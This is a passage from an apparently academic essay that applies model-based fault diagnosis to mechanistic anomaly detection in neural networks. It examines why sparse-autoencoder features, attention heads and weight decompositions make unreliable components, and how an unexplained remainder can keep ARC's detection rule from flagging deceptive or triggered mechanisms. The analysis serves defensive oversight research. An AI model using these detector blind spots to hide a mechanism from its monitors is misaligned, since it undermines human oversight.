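De Kleer and Williams's method can handle this by retracting assumptions about how a device might differ from its model, such as the assumption that there are no short circuits. A builder could therefore add an assumption for each pair of wires that they do not touch. But the benchmark circuit c5315, with 2,307 gates, has more than 2.6 million pairs of gate outputs. Davis kept the search manageable by considering only neighbouring pins, which requires knowing the physical layout as well as the wiring diagram.

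The list can therefore grow to include bridge faults or lost messages, but only after somebody has thought of them.

### A network in which nothing is broken

In a typical network, a unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. When the network's own weights serve as its system description, every unit follows this rule, so the diagnosis is always empty.

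Suppose a network has learned to multiply small numbers but outputs 5 for 2 × 3. When M2 produced 5 from the same inputs, we concluded that it was broken because it is described as a multiplier. No unit in the network has such a description. The network's answer is wrong, but each unit has followed its rule, so replacing one with an identical unit would change nothing.

In de Kleer and Williams's terms, explaining a neural network is theory formation rather than troubleshooting, because a mismatch between prediction and behavior counts against the model of the device rather than the device itself. If an explanation predicts an output of 1 and the network outputs 9, the explanation is wrong. ARC's researchers view their own estimates this way. In his overview of ARC's research, Winer says a heuristic argument can be wrong, but a more sophisticated argument should then account for the failure.

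In mechanistic anomaly detection, researchers have to build an explanation of the trusted set first, then stop revising it and attribute later mismatches to the new input. If they kept revising it after every mismatch, the detector would never raise an alarm. Once they stop, any gaps in the explanation cause false alarms, so this approach is reasonable only if few gaps remain.

### Neurons and attention heads

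Individual neurons are the easiest parts of a network to list, and together they cover all of it, but the behaviour of interest usually involves many of them. Winer considers examining a model one neuron at a time, on the grounds that no single neuron can be deceptive. He rejects this plan because deception depends on how the neurons interact. He wants to divide a network into pieces that are individually harmless and can't "conspire" with one another.

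Conflicts made up of neurons would also be too large to be useful. If a wrong prediction depends on 10,000 neurons, all 10,000 belong to the conflict. If no smaller set is a conflict, each neuron is a minimal diagnosis by itself, so the method would detect something unexpected without narrowing down the cause.

Attention heads are larger units, and they can do more than one job. In the language-switching models that Lasnier and colleagues studied, some heads helped both to process the trigger and to choose the output language. If we labelled one of those heads abnormal, we still wouldn't know which of its jobs had changed. A list of heads would also omit the layers between them.

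### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild a network's activations from a small number of *features*, each a direction in activation space. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something meaningful. The autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly, so the features leave out some of what the network computes.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that the standard measure, the share of variance explained, can make the missing part look very small. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on ten language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. In the middle layers, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the activations lay along a single direction, which comes from a few extremely large values. An autoencoder that reproduces this direction gets a high score even if it does poorly on everything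 else. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of all the variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Across the models, autoencoders with 64 features active at a time left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

The list of features also changes when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. Delisle and Tan ranked features in GPT-2 by how much worse the model's predictions became when each one was removed. About 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in a second run. Of 50 features chosen at random, about 27 would have had no match.

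The most important features can be the least stable. Suppose, for example, that the dominant direction is the first of two coordinates, and the autoencoder has to reproduce the activation (10, 0). It can use one feature along (1, 0) with a strength of 10, or two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) with a strength of about 8.3 each. With two features, the first coordinates add up to 10 and the second coordinates cancel. Both options reproduce the activation exactly, and many other pairs would too.

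In the second version, each feature appears very important. Removing one leaves roughly (5, −6.7) or (5, 6.7), which introduces a large error in the second coordinate. Delisle and Tan found this pattern in real models. In four models, removing only the part of a top feature outside the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole feature.

One remedy is to penalise the total strength of the active features. In the example, the single feature has a total strength of 10 and the pair about 16.7, so the penalty favours the single feature. The table shows how many of the 50 most important features recurred in another run, both for autoencoders that limit only the number of active features and for those that penalise total strength.

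| Model | Share of variance in the dominant direction | Limit on number | Penalty on strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90% | 95% |

When Delisle and Tan added the penalty to the first kind of autoencoder for GPT-2, the share of recurring features rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The number of active features and the reconstruction quality changed by less than 1%. We therefore can't use accuracy to decide which list of features is right, since both lists describe the activations about equally well.

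The list also depends on the text used for training. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders for two Gemma models on text from a single domain, and reports that they explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance than a general-purpose set. This could help with a narrow trusted set, but it creates a risk for anomaly detection. An input from another domain might leave more variance unexplained simply because the autoencoder was not trained on similar text.

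### What an unexplained remainder does to a conflict

Suppose we use features as components and predict the network's output from them. The prediction also assumes that the part the features miss, R, makes no important difference on this input. If the prediction fails, the conflict therefore contains R as well as the features involved. Every conflict contains R for the same reason, so {R} is always a minimal diagnosis, meaning that the unexplained part of the network could by itself account for any anomaly.

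Researchers can do more with R than Sherlock could do with an unknown mode, because they can measure R exactly by subtracting the reconstruction from the real activations. If R is close to zero on the flagged input, they can rule out {R} and concentrate on the features. But with a remainder of 12% to 33%, R will seldom be close to zero.

However, a detector that uses only the size of R can't distinguish a new mechanism from an old one that the explanation never included. Suppose the explanation of the toy network leaves out the term x² − 1. Then R is 8 at x = 3, y = 0, more than five times its standard deviation of about 1.4, even though the cause is an ordinary term that has been active on almost every input.

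A large remainder also prevents ARC's detection rule from flagging anything. With ε = 0.001, a plausibly good sub-explanation has to account for 99.9% of the behaviour on the trusted set. If the full explanation accounts for only 88%, no part of it can reach 99.9%, so there is no plausibly good sub-explanation whose failure would trigger a flag.

Raising ε to 0.15 makes the rule work again but causes many false alarms. In ARC's idealised case, where mechanisms never overlap, the rule would flag every ordinary input whose behaviour came from the unexplained 12%. Delisle and Tan's percentages describe activations in one layer, not the behaviour of the whole model, so we can't infer the false-alarm rate from them. But they suggest current features are far from the coverage the rule needs.

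*Attribution graphs* use features to trace how a model reached one output. Each graph shows which features influenced which others on a single prompt. It can also include nodes for the errors that the features leave, so a researcher can see when an important path goes through them. But the parts and connections vary from prompt to prompt, unlike those in a circuit diagram. The instability of the features matters here too. Delisle and Tan point out that when researchers trace circuits, they decide which features to include by how much damage removing each one does.

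### Dividing up the weights

Another approach is to look for parts in the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method that writes a network's weights as a sum of components, but notes that nobody knows how best to divide a network into mechanisms, "if such mechanisms exist".

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) explains that this earlier method estimates how much each component matters for a given input, then runs the network using only the sum of the most important ones as its weights. Training adjusts the components until this reduced network gives the same answer as the original. It also requires all the components to add up to the original weights, and favours components with a simple structure. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) says the newer stochastic method is more practical because it learns which components matter, while the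 earlier one always kept a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones.

The sum condition gives these components an advantage over features, because no part of the weights is missing. But more than one list of components can satisfy it. For example, a weight of 5 could be split into 2 + 3 or 7 − 2, so the other requirements are needed to decide between them.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also requires that the components causally important for the network's output on a given input be enough to compute that output, whichever other components are included with them. The hitting-set version of ARC's rule relies on a similar assumption, that adding a mechanism never removes a behaviour.

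The toy network can satisfy this requirement if we treat its three terms as components. At x = 3, y = 0, the terms contribute 8, 0 and −2. The first and third matter to the output of 9, and including the second doesn't change it. The earlier counterexample arose because we required only a deviation above 7. The first term alone meets that condition, but the first and third together do not. The requirement avoids this problem because it specifies the network's actual output.

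If a large network met all these conditions, only a few components would matter on each input, so conflicts could be small. But these conditions are goals for training, and a program may meet them only approximately. Any difference between the reduced network's answer and the original's would be another remainder, this one in the behaviour.

### Terms of a heuristic explanation

ARC's own candidates for components are the terms of a heuristic explanation. Winer says that many of ARC's methods produce an estimate by combining terms that are "subjectively" uncorrelated, meaning that the researchers have no reason to expect one term to carry information about another. This is a way of finding components that can't act in coordination.

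He illustrates the idea with the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion). Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40. Ordinary sampling assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones, so it estimates the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's approach assumes that the unchecked scores average zero and are unrelated to the checked ones, so it estimates the average as 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

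A heuristic explanation thus assumes that unexamined terms have no average effect. This may give a good estimate of an average, because many unrelated effects tend to cancel. It is less helpful for a single input, where an unexamined term can be large even if its average is zero, as x² − 1 was at x = 3.

ARC's working estimates so far are for networks with random weights. No comparable figure exists for how much of a trained network's behaviour such an explanation would miss.

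### Hitting sets applied to classifiers

Diagnosis is much easier to apply to a network when the components are its inputs. Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and colleagues, who also worked on diagnosis with many observations, have used hitting sets to explain classifiers' decisions. They look for the smallest sets of input features that guarantee a decision and the smallest sets that could change it.

Suppose a bank's program approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and no debts, or if the applicant has a guarantor. One applicant meets all three conditions and gets the loan.

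| Question | Minimal answers |
|---|---|
| Which facts are enough to guarantee approval? | {income, no debts}; {guarantor} |
| Which facts would have to change for a refusal? | {guarantor, income}; {guarantor, no debts} |

Each row consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other. To get a refusal, we have to change something in every sufficient reason for approval, which means changing the guarantor and either the income or the debts.

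This is an instance of Reiter's theorem. The system description is the program, and each normality assumption is the assumption that a fact about the applicant stays the same. For the observation, we suppose that the program refuses the loan. The conflicts are the sets of facts that make a refusal impossible, and the diagnoses are the smallest sets of facts that could be changed to get a refusal.

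The form has a fixed list of entries and the program is an exact formula, so everything needed for diagnosis is present. A neural network is also an exact formula, although proving that a set of inputs guarantees its decision can take a lot of computing. The method doesn't require understanding the network's internal workings.

For the same reason, it can't make the distinction that ARC needs. Christiano's circuit, for example, outputs 1 for both primes and Carmichael numbers. For the inputs (x = 2, n = 7) and (x = 2, n = 561), the value of n guarantees the output but the value of x does not. The only minimal explanation is therefore {n} in both cases, even though 7 is prime and 561 is a Carmichael number.

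### Finding faulty neurons

The spectrum-based method for locating software bugs can also be applied to a neural network. Neurons take the place of lines of code, and a neuron counts as having run if its activation is above a threshold. The method then ranks neurons by how closely their activity correlates with wrong answers.

Suppose a network gets 20 of 100 test questions wrong. One neuron is active on 18 of the 20 wrong answers and on only 8 of the 80 right ones, so it ranks high. The ranking could help a developer decide where to look or what to retrain. But the neuron may not be faulty if it responds to a difficult type of question that the rest of the network handles badly, and changing it could spoil the eight correct answers.

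The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Almost every neuron takes part in almost every computation, which resembles the problem with the program tcas, where nearly all the tests ran the same lines. The ranking requires examples of wrong answers, so it can't be computed when every output looks right, the situation mechanistic anomaly detection is meant for.

### Can an explanation supply the parts?

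A defender of the comparison could reply that diagnosis does not require designed parts. De Kleer and Williams allow a "constituent" to be a component, a process or a step in a logical inference. The steps of an explanation could therefore be the components, each with its own default assumption. ARC's rule already does something like this by removing parts of an explanation to test whether the rest still accounts for the output.

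The reply is right about the logic, since Reiter's theorem applies to any finite list of assumptions, whatever its source. Its usefulness for trained networks depends on whether learned parts can serve the same function in diagnosis as designed ones.

The evidence that the list is stable across runs is mixed. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders with the dominant direction removed, and in the models affected by the problem, 73% to 99.5% of the 50 most important features then recurred in another run. But across the whole list, only 44% to 68% of features recurred, whether or not they removed that direction. Rarely active features tend to have low importance scores, because removing them harms few predictions. The stable part of the list may therefore leave out the rare mechanisms that matter most for detection.

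This instability might not prevent detection. Detectors built from two lists that divide up the network differently could still flag the same inputs. Researchers could check this by training several sets of features, building a detector from each and comparing the alarms. Instability is more serious for finding the cause of an alarm, since using one list might lead researchers to a single feature, while using another might lead them to two features that usually cancel each other out.

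An incomplete explanation might also be good enough. Livingstone's model left out most of the spacecraft's physics and still supported useful diagnoses, but its builders knew what they were leaving out and had decided that it didn't affect recovery. The unexplained part of a network's activations is whatever the training method failed to capture, so nobody can say in advance whether it matters.

Learned parts also have weaker rules than M1, whose rule covers every input. A label such as "diamond present" usually summarises the inputs on which researchers have seen a feature become active. It doesn't specify what the feature should do when a thief puts a fake diamond on the pressure plate.

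The hardest thing to learn is the standard of correctness. Suppose an engineer has no design for the multiplier-adder device and works out its normal behaviour from a trusted set of past readings. The engineer doesn't know that M1's bit was already stuck during those readings. With A = 3 and C = 2, M1 always put out 4, so the learned description gives 4 as the normal value, and the stuck bit will never raise an alarm on these inputs. If someone later repairs M1, it will put out 6, and the detector will flag the correct answer as an anomaly.
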